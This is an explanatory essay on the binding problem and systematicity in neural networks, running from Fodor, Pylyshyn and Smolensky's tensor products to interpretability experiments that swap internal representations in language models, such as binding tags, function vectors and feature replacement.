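The simplest way to combine two vectors is to add them, number by number. Let John be (1, 0) and Mary be (0, 1). Their sum is (1, 1), whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John. Adding a vector for loving doesn't help, because it is the same in both cases. The sum preserves who is involved but not who loves whom. Researchers call keeping track of which thing goes with which role or property "binding", and they call the difficulty of doing this in a network the "binding problem".

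Fodor and Pylyshyn considered some connectionists' suggestion of building roles into the features. "John loves Mary" would then consist of the features John-as-agent (the one who acts), loves and Mary-as-patient (the one acted on). These features distinguish it from "Mary loves John", but they don't distinguish "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" from "John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally", because both have the same set of features.

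More specific features, such as "agent of loving Mary", would remove the ambiguity. But Fodor and Pylyshyn calculated that the network would then need roughly as many basic features as English has sentences. They also pointed out that John-as-agent would be no more related to John-as-patient than to "has a handle", so a network could have either John feature without the other.

Another method is to set aside a separate group of units for each role. NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English, read seven letters at a time and had a separate pool of units for each position. A network could likewise reserve two units for the lover and two for the loved. "John loves Mary" would then be (1, 0, 0, 1) and "Mary loves John" would be (0, 1, 1, 0). This solves the binding problem, but John has different units in different roles, each with its own connections. What the network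 learns about John as a lover need not carry over to John as someone Mary loves.

### Tensor products

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, described a more general solution, which he had begun to develop in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He represents each role by a vector as well, and binds a person to a role by multiplying every number in the person's vector by every number in the role's vector. The result is a grid of numbers called the tensor product, written with the sign ⊗. The number in row i and column j is the person's i-th number multiplied by the role's j-th number. To represent a whole sentence, the network adds the grids for its parts:

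"John loves Mary" = John ⊗ agent + Mary ⊗ patient

Let the agent role be (1, 0) and the patient role be (0, 1). John ⊗ agent then has 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and Mary ⊗ patient has 1 in the bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere. Adding them gives the grid for "John loves Mary" in the first column of numbers below. The same procedure for "Mary loves John" gives the other grid.

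| | "John loves Mary" | "Mary loves John" |
|---|---|---|
| top row | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| bottom row | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The two sentences now have different representations, although they use the same four vectors. To identify the person who loves, the network multiplies the grid by the agent vector, (1, 0). It multiplies each row's numbers by the corresponding numbers in the vector and adds the results. For "John loves Mary", the top row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0. The result is (1, 0), the vector for John. For "Mary loves John", the same calculation gives (0, 1), the vector for Mary. Multiplying the grid by the patient vector gives the person who is loved.

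So far this is the method of separate slots, since the left column of each grid holds the lover and the right column the person loved. Smolensky showed that most earlier schemes were special cases of his. The general method also works when the patterns for people and roles overlap. Let John be (0.6, 0.8), Mary (0.8, −0.6), the agent role (0.8, 0.6) and the patient role (0.6, −0.8). "John loves Mary" then has the rows (0.96, −0.28) and (0.28, 0.96). Both John and Mary contribute to all four numbers, and neither column belongs to a single role. Multiplying this grid by the agent vector still gives exactly John's vector, (0.6, 0.8), because 0.96 × 0.8 − 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.6 and 0.28 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.6 = 0.8.

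The calculation works because the two role vectors are at right angles, so the patient's contribution cancels out when the network retrieves the agent. In two dimensions, only two directions can be at right angles to each other. If we add a third role for the place, with the vector (1, 0), to represent "John loves Mary in the park", retrieving the agent gives John plus 0.8 times the park. Smolensky noted that a network can recover the parts exactly until the structure exceeds its capacity, after which the representation degrades gradually. Longer role vectors allow more roles to be at right angles to each other.

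If a network represents Fodor and Pylyshyn's sentence about two couples by adding the grid for "John loves Mary" to the grid for "Bill hates Sally", multiplying the result by the agent vector gives the sum of the vectors for John and Bill. In Smolensky's method, a whole grid can also fill a role, so the network can instead bind one grid to a role for the first clause and the other to a role for the second. This gives a three-dimensional block of numbers. Multiplying the block by the first clause's vector recovers the first grid, and multiplying that grid by the agent vector recovers the vector for John. The drawback is the block's size. With 1,000 numbers for each person, 10 for each role and 10 for each clause, it contains 100,000 numbers.

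Transformers were not designed to compute tensor products, but a talk abstract from the Australian National University proposes that attention lets them do "fuzzy" binding.

### Whether the parts are really there

In 1990, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that the constituents of a tensor product are not present the way the constituents of a sentence are. When the tape machine writes "John loves Mary", the word "John" is on the tape, and the machine can respond to it. In Smolensky's network, only the activations of the units, such as 0.96 and −0.28, have effects. John ⊗ agent was one of the terms added to produce them, but it doesn't exist as a separate state after the addition. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that a constituent that isn't there can't cause anything, and so can't explain why a system that handles "John loves Mary" also handles "Mary loves John".

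The arithmetic gives this objection some force. The first grid for "John loves Mary" had the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). In another network, Bill and the agent role could both be (0.6, 0.8), while Sally and the patient role could both be (0.8, −0.6). Its grid for "Bill loves Sally" would be the same. So the numbers alone don't determine which constituents a grid has, just as 8 could be the sum of 3 and 5 or of 6 and 2.

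Tim van Gelder's *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989) had already offered a way to describe the difference between the two kinds of system. A scheme of representation has concatenative compositionality if a complex expression always contains tokens of its constituents, as written English does. It has functional compositionality if there are reliable general procedures for building complex expressions from their constituents and for recovering those constituents. Written English has both, but a scheme can have functional compositionality without concatenative compositionality.

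Van Gelder's example is the logician Kurt Gödel's method of writing logical formulas as numbers. If the number for "not" is 3 and the number for P is 5, then the number for "not P" is 2³ × 3⁵, or 1944. You can recover the 3 and the 5 by counting how many times 1944 can be divided by 2 and by 3, but the numeral 1944 contains neither digit. Van Gelder classed tensor products with such schemes and summed up the connectionist position in the slogan "representations of structure need not be structured representations".

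He also thought the distinction answered the charge that such networks merely implement a Classical system. Classical theorists insisted that their symbols were physically present and had effects, so a network whose constituents were only recoverable would not implement such a system. But recoverable constituents explain systematic behaviour only if the network uses them, and van Gelder admitted that connectionists had hardly begun to build processes that did. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) later listed several more models and said it was generally unclear whether any of them met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

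Smolensky replied that a network can represent symbolic structures without processing them symbolically. A Classical program applies rules to a sentence one after another. Smolensky wanted networks to process the whole pattern at once by balancing many weak constraints, and he thought symbolic descriptions would be useful but only approximate. A network that merely implemented a symbol system might be faster and more tolerant of hardware faults, he wrote, but it would be "just as brittle". Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, described the vectors as encoding Classical trees and maintained that Smolensky's solution still didn't work.

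For a language model, the worry about causes seems easier to answer than the worry about implementation. The grid alone doesn't determine whether it contains John or Bill, but the rest of the network can. If the later weights find the lover by multiplying the grid by (1, 0), they get John's vector, and if they multiply by (0.6, 0.8), they get Bill's. Replacing John with someone else in the agent role changes what the later weights receive, even if no unit is dedicated to John. The same weights also find the lover, whoever it is, which is close to what Davies meant by a causal common factor.

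Fodor and McLaughlin would still object that nothing forces a network to work like this. As with the behavioural tests, that objection applies to connectionism as a theory of all human minds, not to a particular model whose weights do work like this.

Transformers also have something closer to symbols on a tape, because the vectors for "kettle" and "empty" are at different positions. But attention keeps changing these vectors, so they aren't fixed like printed words.

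### The same word in different sentences

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that systematicity depends on words making roughly the same contribution wherever they occur. Someone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John" only because "loves" means the same in both. Idioms are the exception, since knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean doesn't help anyone work out that a man who kicked the bucket has died.

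They suspected that people overestimate how often context changes what a word means. "Chicken" means an animal in "feed the chicken" and food in "chicken to eat", but they thought the word has both meanings regardless of context. If "feed the" could make a word for food mean an animal, "feed the pork" would make sense too.

Some of the changes in a language model's vectors look like this sort of choice between meanings. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives the example of "May", which can be a month or a verb. When the prompt makes clear that it is the month, the vectors for the twelve months form an increasingly circular pattern from layer to layer, as we might expect for a repeating calendar. The prompt has helped the model settle on one of two concepts, each of which could still be a stable constituent.

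Coffee is a harder case. At a meeting in 1984, Pylyshyn suggested that connectionists could find a network's representation of coffee by subtracting its representation of a cup without coffee from its representation of a cup with coffee. Smolensky (1988), in *Proper treatment of connectionism*, imagined doing this in a network whose units stand for simple features. The subtraction leaves features such as a hot liquid, a burnt smell, a brown liquid with a flat top surface and a brown liquid touching porcelain. Together they represent only coffee in a cup. The same subtraction for a can of coffee, a coffee tree or a man with coffee would leave quite different features. For example, a can usually contains dry grounds, so the features left would not include a hot liquid.

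Smolensky concluded that a constituent in such a network depends on its context. The vectors for coffee in different contexts share overlapping features, which lead the network to process them in similar ways. He thought this similarity does nearly the same job as the identical printed word "coffee" does in a symbol system. He also noted that some features, such as brown liquid touching porcelain, belong only to the coffee and cup together.

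This view is plausible, but it leaves open how much resemblance is enough. If a network's vector for "empty" in sentences about kettles had almost nothing in common with its vector for "empty" in sentences about baths, calling them one constituent would be misleading. Researchers can now measure this resemblance. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) distinguishes how much the vectors for one concept vary across contexts from how the vectors for different concepts relate within a single context.

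### Relations that stay the same

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, studied relations between concepts. They gave language models a reverse dictionary task, in which the model reads a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and has to supply the word, "moon". Each prompt began with examples of other descriptions and their words. The open model LLaMA3-70B gave exactly the right word 79.5% of the time with one example and 89.5% of the time with 24.

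In a variation, one misleading example paired the same description the model was then asked about with an arbitrary symbol or word. When this was the only example, the model copied the wrong answer. As Xu and colleagues added correct examples of other concepts, it shifted towards the right word. So information about other concepts affected how the model interpreted this one, and it was not just looking up the description in its prompt.

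Xu and colleagues then made a table for each prompt showing how similar the model's vectors were for every pair of concepts, and measured how well the tables agreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the table from a prompt with one example scored 0.80 against the table from 120 examples, and the table from 24 examples scored 0.97. The model's accuracy rose almost exactly in step with this agreement. They concluded that the model had arrived at a "context-independent" structure of concepts. Other models whose tables were more like LLaMA3-70B's also tended to do better on a range of language and reasoning tasks.

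This is good evidence that the relations between concepts are stable, but the vectors themselves can change while those relations stay the same. Suppose that John is (1, 0) and Mary is (0, 1) in one context, and that both vectors are rotated by ninety degrees in another, so John is (0, 1) and Mary is (−1, 0). The two vectors are at right angles in both contexts, so a table of similarities would be identical. But a later layer that detected John by the direction (1, 0) would fail to detect him in the second context. To reuse the constituent, the network would also have to keep track of the rotation.

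The contexts in this experiment were also lists of other dictionary entries. The model had to identify a kettle from a description, rather than represent one as hot or empty, so the result is only indirect evidence about whether the concept stays the same across different thoughts.

### Changes in a constant direction

A more direct test is whether a change of context moves every vector in the same way. Suppose the vector for a kettle is (0, 0) and the vector for a bath is (1, 0) in one context. If a second context adds (0, 1) to both, the kettle becomes (0, 1) and the bath becomes (1, 1). The first number then represents the object and the second represents the context, and each can change without affecting the other. But if the second context moves the kettle to (0, 1) and the bath to (1, −1), no single direction represents the context.

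Researchers can detect the difference with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a feature from a network's activations. A probe that has learned from kettles alone to recognise the context, by checking whether the second number is high, will also work for baths in the first arrangement but will get them wrong in the second. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) applied tests of this kind to models that met the same stimuli in different hidden contexts. In sessions where the models showed inference, a change of context moved the vectors for different stimuli in nearly parallel directions, whereas in the other sessions the direction varied between stimuli. The parallel pattern was strongest in the higher layers.

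The pattern is what we would expect if the model represented the stimulus and the context as separate parts that it could combine freely. It appeared when the model could draw inferences and not when it couldn't, which suggests that it is related to how the model solves the task. But this association doesn't show which causes which. A hidden context in an experiment is also much simpler to combine with a stimulus than most properties people think about.

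*Everyone Was Right* (2026) found that the vectors of ordinary words separate less neatly into reusable parts. It considers the same word in two different uses. If a word's vector were just the sum of one part from the word and one from the type of use, switching from one use to the other would move every word's vector by the same amount. Any departure from that shared shift is an interaction, which is specific to that word in that use, like Smolensky's brown liquid touching porcelain.

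The interaction grew through the layers. In six models, 79 to 92% of the interaction at the deepest layer depended on how the model processed the particular target word. The words before the target word differed between its two uses, and the model carried this difference forward whatever word came next, which accounted for the other 8 to 21%.

These two results could both be right, even though one found cleaner separation in the higher layers and the other found more interaction, because a vector with thousands of numbers has room for a part that stays the same across contexts and a part that doesn't. *Everyone Was Right* presents evidence that words' representations are both abstract and holistic. A model could use the stable part to draw general conclusions about emptiness and the rest to predict how people talk about empty kettles in particular.

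Measurements of similarity and direction can't show whether a model reuses parts of its vectors. A probe trained to detect emptiness in sentences about kettles might also detect it in sentences about baths, even if the model's later layers don't use the component the probe found.

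## Experiments that swap representations inside a model

In a thought experiment, while Wanda hears "Harry is bald", a surgeon replaces her state for Harry with a copy of the state she is in when she hears about John. Wanda should then judge that the sentence is true if and only if John is bald. The same operation would not work on Sam, because he has no state for John apart from his states for whole sentences. Nobody can do this to a person, but researchers can do it to a language model by saving its activations from one text and inserting them while it processes another.

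### Why a probe is not enough

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Suppose two numbers in the activations are both 1 when a sentence describes something empty and both 0 otherwise, and the later layers use only the second. A probe that learned to read the first number would always be right, but changing that number would have no effect on the model's output. Vegner and colleagues cite work in which probes recovered properties that made no difference to the network's task, and even properties that varied at random in the data.

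Millière and Buckner use verb agreement to explain how researchers can check whether a model uses the information a probe detects in its activations. Researchers train a probe to tell whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, then remove only that information from the activations. When Lasri and colleagues did this in 2022, the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

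The model's mistakes provide another check. Suppose it writes "are" after a singular subject, and the probe reads the subject as plural. Researchers can shift the activations towards the pattern for singular subjects. If the model then writes "is", its original mistake probably came from representing the subject as plural.

Swapping one representation for another is more informative than removing information, because the researcher predicts a particular answer that the model would not otherwise have given. Removing information shows that a model needs it, but a damaged model can fail for many reasons.

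### How an interchange intervention works

Take a prompt that says that the kettle is empty and asks what comes out when someone tips it. The model should answer "nothing". A second prompt says that the kettle is full of tea, and the model should answer "tea". A researcher who thinks that a certain part of the activations represents the kettle's contents can test this in four steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and check that it answers them correctly.
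2. Save the relevant part of the activations from the second prompt.
3. Run the model on the first prompt again, and replace the same part of its activations with the saved part.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the model answers "tea".

This is an interchange intervention. The researcher repeats it with many pairs of prompts and reports how often the model gives the predicted answer. The success rate means little without a comparison, since a model choosing at random among three possible answers would give the predicted one a third of the time.

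An experiment can reveal how the model combines representations only if it swaps them somewhere between the input and the last layer. Before the first layer, replacing the numbers for "empty" with the numbers for "full" is equivalent to editing the prompt. By the last layer, the activations at the end of the prompt have already determined the answer, so copying them just copies the answer.

The copied part can also be smaller than the whole list of numbers at a position. If the researcher thinks that the model represents the kettle's contents along a direction u of length 1, she can replace only the component in that direction:

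new list = h + (s·u − h·u)u

Here h is the list from the first prompt and s is the list from the second. The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. For example, if u is (0.6, 0.8), h is (1, 0) and s is (0, 2), then s·u is 1.6 and h·u is 0.6, so the new list is (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8), or (1.6, 0.8). Its component along u is now 1.6, as in the second prompt, and its component at right angles to u is still 0.8, as in the first.

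Researchers also need controls. Inserting a random list of the same size should not produce the predicted answer, and copying a representation from another prompt about an empty kettle should not change the answer. If two swaps ought to cancel out, making both should restore the original answer.

### What a convincing result needs

A high success rate may not meet Evans's requirement. If the model has one state for emptiness, a state copied from a sentence about a bath should work in a sentence about a kettle. A state that works only between sentences with the same template may encode the template rather than emptiness. The swap should also produce the combination the researcher predicted without changing the rest of the content. The model should still treat the kettle as a kettle, and its answers about the bath should stay the same.

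The swap should also affect what follows from the new state. If the model now outputs that the kettle is full, it should also output that the kettle is heavier than before and doesn't need filling. Edits to the Eiffel Tower's location often failed this sort of test. Finally, the swap should work for combinations that hardly anyone writes about, such as a bath full of gravel. A model trained on thousands of sentences about full kettles may have a routine just for them, which the swap merely triggers.

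A state can pass some of these tests without showing that it recombines. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a pattern in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that seems to stand for the Golden Gate Bridge. It became active when the model was given descriptions of the bridge in various languages or pictures of it. It peaked only for this bridge, which suggests that it didn't just stand for bridges or famous landmarks. When researchers amplified it, the model turned every conversation to the bridge, even answering "The Golden Gate Bridge itself" when asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

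So the pattern recurs across contexts and affects the output. But a model that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge whatever the question isn't combining its representation of the bridge with other representations in an orderly way. A better test would be to ask the model for the height or colour of a different bridge, replace its state for that bridge with its state for the Golden Gate Bridge, and check whether the answer changed to the Golden Gate Bridge's height or colour.

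### Binding vectors

Feng and Steinhardt came closer to this in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023). A typical prompt says that Alice's home is the capital of France and Bob's is the capital of Thailand, and then asks which city Bob lives in. They ran most of their experiments on LLaMA-30b, a model with about 30 billion weights.

The researchers first replaced the activations at "France" with activations from the same place in a prompt about another country. The model then gave the new country's capital as Alice's home, and its answer about Bob stayed the same. When they replaced the activations for both Alice's name and her country, the model answered correctly about the new person, and its answers about Alice were close to guesses. Since the inserted activations stood for a country and the model answered with its capital, the model also drew a small inference from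 them.

This shows that a state from one prompt works in another, but not how the model keeps track of which country goes with which person. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that it attaches a tag to each item, and that a person and a country with matching tags belong together. If the tag is a vector that the model simply adds, then

activations at "France" = France + tag 1

activations at "Thailand" = Thailand + tag 2

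The names have their own tags. To answer a question about Alice, the model selects the country whose tag matches hers. This avoids the binding problem that comes from adding the vectors together, because each word keeps its own vector at its own position.

To isolate the tags, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the average difference between the activations for the second country and the first from 500 samples. Since the countries varied, their contributions averaged out, leaving roughly tag 2 − tag 1. They added this difference to the activations for France and subtracted it from those for Thailand. If the hypothesis was right, the model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The table shows how often the model's answers matched the original text.

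| What the researchers changed | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 99% | 100% |
| the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| the names' tags | 0% | 1% |
| both sets of tags | 97% | 99% |
| both, using random vectors of the same size | 97% | 100% |

Swapping either set of tags made the model give the other person's city almost every time. Swapping both restored the original answers, so neither swap had simply broken the model. The random vectors had almost no effect.

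The tags also worked outside the task they came from. With three people in the prompt, Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags, which reduced the model to guessing, and then added tags estimated from other tasks. Accuracy rose to 80% with tags from a task about fruit, 71% with tags from one about coloured shapes, and 47% with tags from one with longer answers. Tags from the original task gave 88%, and random vectors gave 31%, about chance. All the sufficiently large models they tested in two families used tags, and the swaps worked better in larger models. But they also found a question-answering task on which a model bound items in a different way.

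In Evans's terms, replacing the name changes what the thought is about, and replacing the country changes the property of living in a certain place. The experiment is good evidence that the model can make both changes with the same tagging system. But as Vegner and colleagues point out, it doesn't test systematicity, because the subject and object can't change places in a sentence like "Alice lives in Paris." So it doesn't show whether the model uses the same state for John in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John."

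### Finding an item in a longer list

Two pairs of people and countries are easy to keep track of. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models, with 2 billion to 72 billion weights, on lists of up to twenty pairs to find out what a model looks up when it answers a question about one of the pairs.

In their illustration, the original prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. A second prompt says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copy the activations at the end of the second prompt into the first, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. They chose the prompts so that each hypothesis predicts a different answer:

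| What the copied activations carry | Predicted answer to "What does Tim love?" |
|---|---|
| nothing that affects the answer | tea |
| the position of the pair the question was about, the second | jam |
| the person the question was about, Ann | ale |
| a pointer to the answer, pie | pie |

Earlier researchers had concluded from short lists that models use position. A small Gemma model given twenty groups of items did so for the first and last groups, but position explained only about 20% of the results for the middle groups. There the model relied more on the person or on the pointer, and some of its answers came from neighbouring groups. An account that combined all three mechanisms scored 0.95 for how closely it matched the model's probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than treating every answer as equally likely.

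Copying a pointer to "pie" and copying the answer "pie" would produce the same result. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that Ann loved cod, which didn't appear in the first prompt. When they copied activations from the layer they had been using, the model did not answer "cod", as we would expect if the activations held a pointer to a word missing from the first prompt. When they copied activations from one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, it did answer "cod".

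If the model always looked up Ann by a state for Ann, it would resemble Wanda. Looking up the second pair works for any person and any food, but a state for "second" isn't a way of thinking about Ann. The model uses a mixture of these routes that depends on where Ann appears in the list. Evans's constraint allows several routes to the same thought, but researchers who find one route in a short prompt can't assume that the model relies on it elsewhere.

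The experiment mainly concerns changes of subject. Like the capitals experiment, it doesn't put the same item in both roles, because Ann can love pie but pie can't love Ann.

### Function vectors

Other experiments copy representations of relations rather than of things. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a language model usually continues with "dirty", because it has inferred from the examples that the task is to give opposites. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the state that represents such a task.

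Each layer of a transformer has several attention mechanisms, or heads, working in parallel. Todd and colleagues gave models prompts with the answers shuffled, so that "hot" might go with "small". They then replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output on correct prompts, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, they took the ten heads with the largest effects and added up their average outputs for each task, calling the sum a function vector.

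They then gave the models a single word with no examples and added the vector to the activations. Across six tasks, such as giving opposites, plurals and capital cities, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2 with 70 billion weights. These figures count only the words that the models got right when they had ten examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J had to complete "When I think of the word [word], it usually means", it produced the opposite 67.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% without the vector.

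So one state can lead the model to apply the same relation to many different words, in contexts very different from the ones the state came from. This is equivalent to swapping the predicate while keeping the subject, because the model applies a different relation to the same word in the prompt.

Todd and colleagues also tested whether the vectors themselves combine. For the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to copy the first item, another to copy the last, and a third to give the capital of the first. They formed a vector for a fourth task by arithmetic:

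capital of the last = copy the last + capital of the first − copy the first

With this vector GPT-J gave the right capital 60% of the time, compared with 15% for a vector extracted directly from examples of the fourth task and 32% for ten examples in the prompt. The same method was right only 7% of the time for the opposite of the last word and 6% for its French translation. If the model had freely reusable states for "last" and for each relation, the arithmetic should have worked about as well for opposites as for capitals. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that research on function vectors has mostly used tasks that are easy to infer from examples and have one-token answers.

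### The same relation in another format

Evans's constraint also requires that the ability be the same from one thought to the next. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) tested this by changing the format of the question. In Llama 3.1 models, the function vectors for opposites were similar whether the examples were in English or French. But the vectors from multiple-choice questions about opposites were closer to those for other multiple-choice tasks than to the other vectors for opposites. A function vector seems to represent both the relation and the format of the question.

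The researchers then looked for heads whose outputs depended on the relation and not on the format. They added up the outputs of the three best heads and called the result a concept vector. The similarity between concept vectors for the same relation averaged about 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between multiple-choice and open questions, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The researchers found no stable vector for "previous" and "next". The models represented the order of familiar lists, such as the days of the week, but not in a way that carried over to finding the letter after an asterisk.

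In a larger study, *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared the two kinds of vector using seven relations, three formats and four models with up to 72 billion weights. The two kinds came from sets of attention heads that hardly overlapped. In the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1, they shared none of their top twenty heads and only six of their top hundred.

To compare the effects of the vectors, the researchers used prompts that mixed examples of opposites with examples of French translation. Each prompt ended with a word such as "salty". Without intervention, Llama favoured the French word "salé" and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The researchers then added vectors for opposites. The table lists the tokens whose probability rose most and the increases in percentage points.

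| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| opposites in English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| opposites in French | beginnings of French words, +31 and +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| multiple-choice questions | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector carries over the format of the prompts it came from, so one taken from multiple-choice prompts makes the model begin a multiple-choice answer even when the new prompt isn't multiple-choice. The concept vector is much better at meeting the condition that the same state should work in different contexts. But it is worse at meeting the condition that transplanting the state should produce the new combination, since it had little effect when the prompt contained no examples. The mixed prompts already included some opposites, so the concept vector may only have shifted the model toward one of two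 tasks it had already recognised.

This is a serious problem for anyone who takes function vectors as evidence of concepts. The state that most strongly drives the behaviour depends on the format, and the state that stays the same across formats has less influence. The model may combine the two, using one for the relation and the other for how to answer. Earlier experiments by Opiełka and colleagues give some support to this, since the concept vector sometimes represented the right relation when the model answered wrongly.

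*From Stories to Features* (2026) suggests that the effect of a prompt's format may be separable from the representation of a concept. It compares vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts in three models with 8 or 9 billion weights. Changing the format moved the vectors, but mostly in the same few directions for all the concepts. Ten directions accounted for 71 to 75% of the movement, compared with less than 1% if the vectors had moved in random directions. A model could therefore represent a concept and a format as two parts that it adds together. Swapping experiments would be needed to test whether the later layers treat them as separate parts.

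### Replacing Texas

The most widely known swap comes from Anthropic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it might have learned to go straight from Dallas and "capital" to Austin.

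A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network, easier to interpret, to imitate parts of the model. Its units, which they call features, often correspond to recognisable concepts. They found groups of features for Dallas, for Texas, for capitals and for producing the name of a capital, and traced how each group influenced the others. They then checked the result in the original model.

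Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with the capital of another state. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model produce something that wasn't a capital. The two parts of the task therefore depend on partly separate internal states.

For the swap, the researchers used a prompt about the state containing Oakland to find the features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The prompt still contained the word "Dallas", but the model used the inserted state and answered "Sacramento".

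In Evans's terms, this swaps the thing that the thought is about while keeping the rest of the thought. The researchers activated features for California and not for Sacramento, so they did not insert the new answer directly. But the model could have learned the capital of each state as a separate fact. A more demanding test would make the same replacement in prompts about the state's governor, its largest river and its neighbours. If the same internal state for California gave the right answers to all of them, it would be like Wanda's state for John.

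Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so the model's answer doesn't depend only on its representation of Texas. They had to insert features more strongly when the replacement wasn't a US state, and suggest that such features may fit the mechanism less naturally. This matters for the generality constraint, which requires a thinker with the concept of a capital to be able to apply it beyond the most familiar cases. The researchers report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are the successes.

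### Names that can stand for anything

As with the behavioural tests, researchers can rule out help from the training text by training a small transformer themselves. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, used short programs that assign values to variables. For example, a program might contain the lines k = 5, b = 2, m = k and c = b. To find the value of m, the model has to follow the chain from m to k to 5 and ignore b and c. The chains had up to four steps.

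Early in training, the model guessed numbers at random. It then learned a shallow rule that favoured variables from early in the program. Later it developed a systematic way of following the chains, which keeps track of the variables' values across its layers. Millière and Buckner say the model uses its vector space as a kind of addressable memory, in which it can store a value under a name and look it up again.

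Since any variable can have any value, no combination is more familiar than another, as a full kettle is more familiar than a bath full of gravel. The task also comes closer than the others to swapping roles. In "m = k", the variable k supplies the value, and in "k = m" it receives one. A model that followed such chains reliably would have to handle k in both positions, as systematicity requires. But these variables have no meaning outside their program, so success shows that a transformer can learn to recombine symbols, not that it has a concept of anything the symbols stand for.

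Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, studied a compact transformer that could combine known parts into new structures. They identified the circuit, or set of network components, that carries out the task and checked it by disabling components. They then used their description of the circuit to edit the model's activations and change its behaviour in predictable ways. According to Millière and Buckner, some attention heads passed on information about the positions of items, and others fetched a function's arguments, the items it applies to.

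To tell whether John or Mary does the loving, a system also needs to track each name's position and its role in the relation. A circuit that does this for arbitrary items would supply the general way of combining words that Wright found missing from Wanda's twenty states. Tang and colleagues found such a circuit in a model trained on an artificial task. Their result shows that the transformer design allows these circuits, but leaves open how much a chatbot uses them.

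### States that a model never enters

Critics can object that an intervention may put a model into a state that no text would produce. We might learn little about how the model normally works from its behaviour in that state, just as we learn little about how a person walks from a muscle's response to an electric shock. Researchers who amplified the Golden Gate Bridge pattern pushed the model well outside its usual range. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, which goes beyond switching them off. In 2025 experiments, Opiełka and colleagues got the best results from concept vectors by multiplying them by ten.

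Copying activations from a real run reduces the problem, because the model has at least been in the copied state, but the combination can still be unnatural. Feng and Steinhardt, for example, swapped the activations at an earlier word and held those at later words fixed, whereas a model that had read the new text would have recomputed them. They did this to see what the swapped state contributed by itself.

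In Feng and Steinhardt's experiment, random vectors of the same size changed almost nothing. It is therefore unlikely that the model switched cities because of a general disturbance rather than a change to the tags.

After inserting the state for California, a researcher can also run the unaltered model on a prompt about California and check whether the two runs have similar later activations and lead to the same answers to further questions. She can also increase the strength of an intervention gradually, since an effect that appears at ordinary strength is better evidence than one that needs ten times that strength. Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's output, because some of the effects on other features follow automatically from how they carry out the intervention.

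The objection has a limit, though, because Evans's constraint covers thoughts that the thinker may never have had, so a test of it should produce some unfamiliar states. Reading about a bath full of gravel may put a model into a state it never entered in training. An unfamiliar combination of familiar parts is a fair test as long as the model could have reached that state by reading a sentence.

### Mappings that can fit anything

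Another objection is that some methods of finding the part to swap are too flexible. Feng and Steinhardt copied activations, or added and subtracted them. Other researchers train a mapping that translates a model's activations into the steps of an algorithm they think the model follows. They change one step, translate the result back into activations and let the model continue. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping can be, it can fit any algorithm to any network under fairly mild assumptions. In its experiments, swaps with such mappings achieved perfect scores even on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

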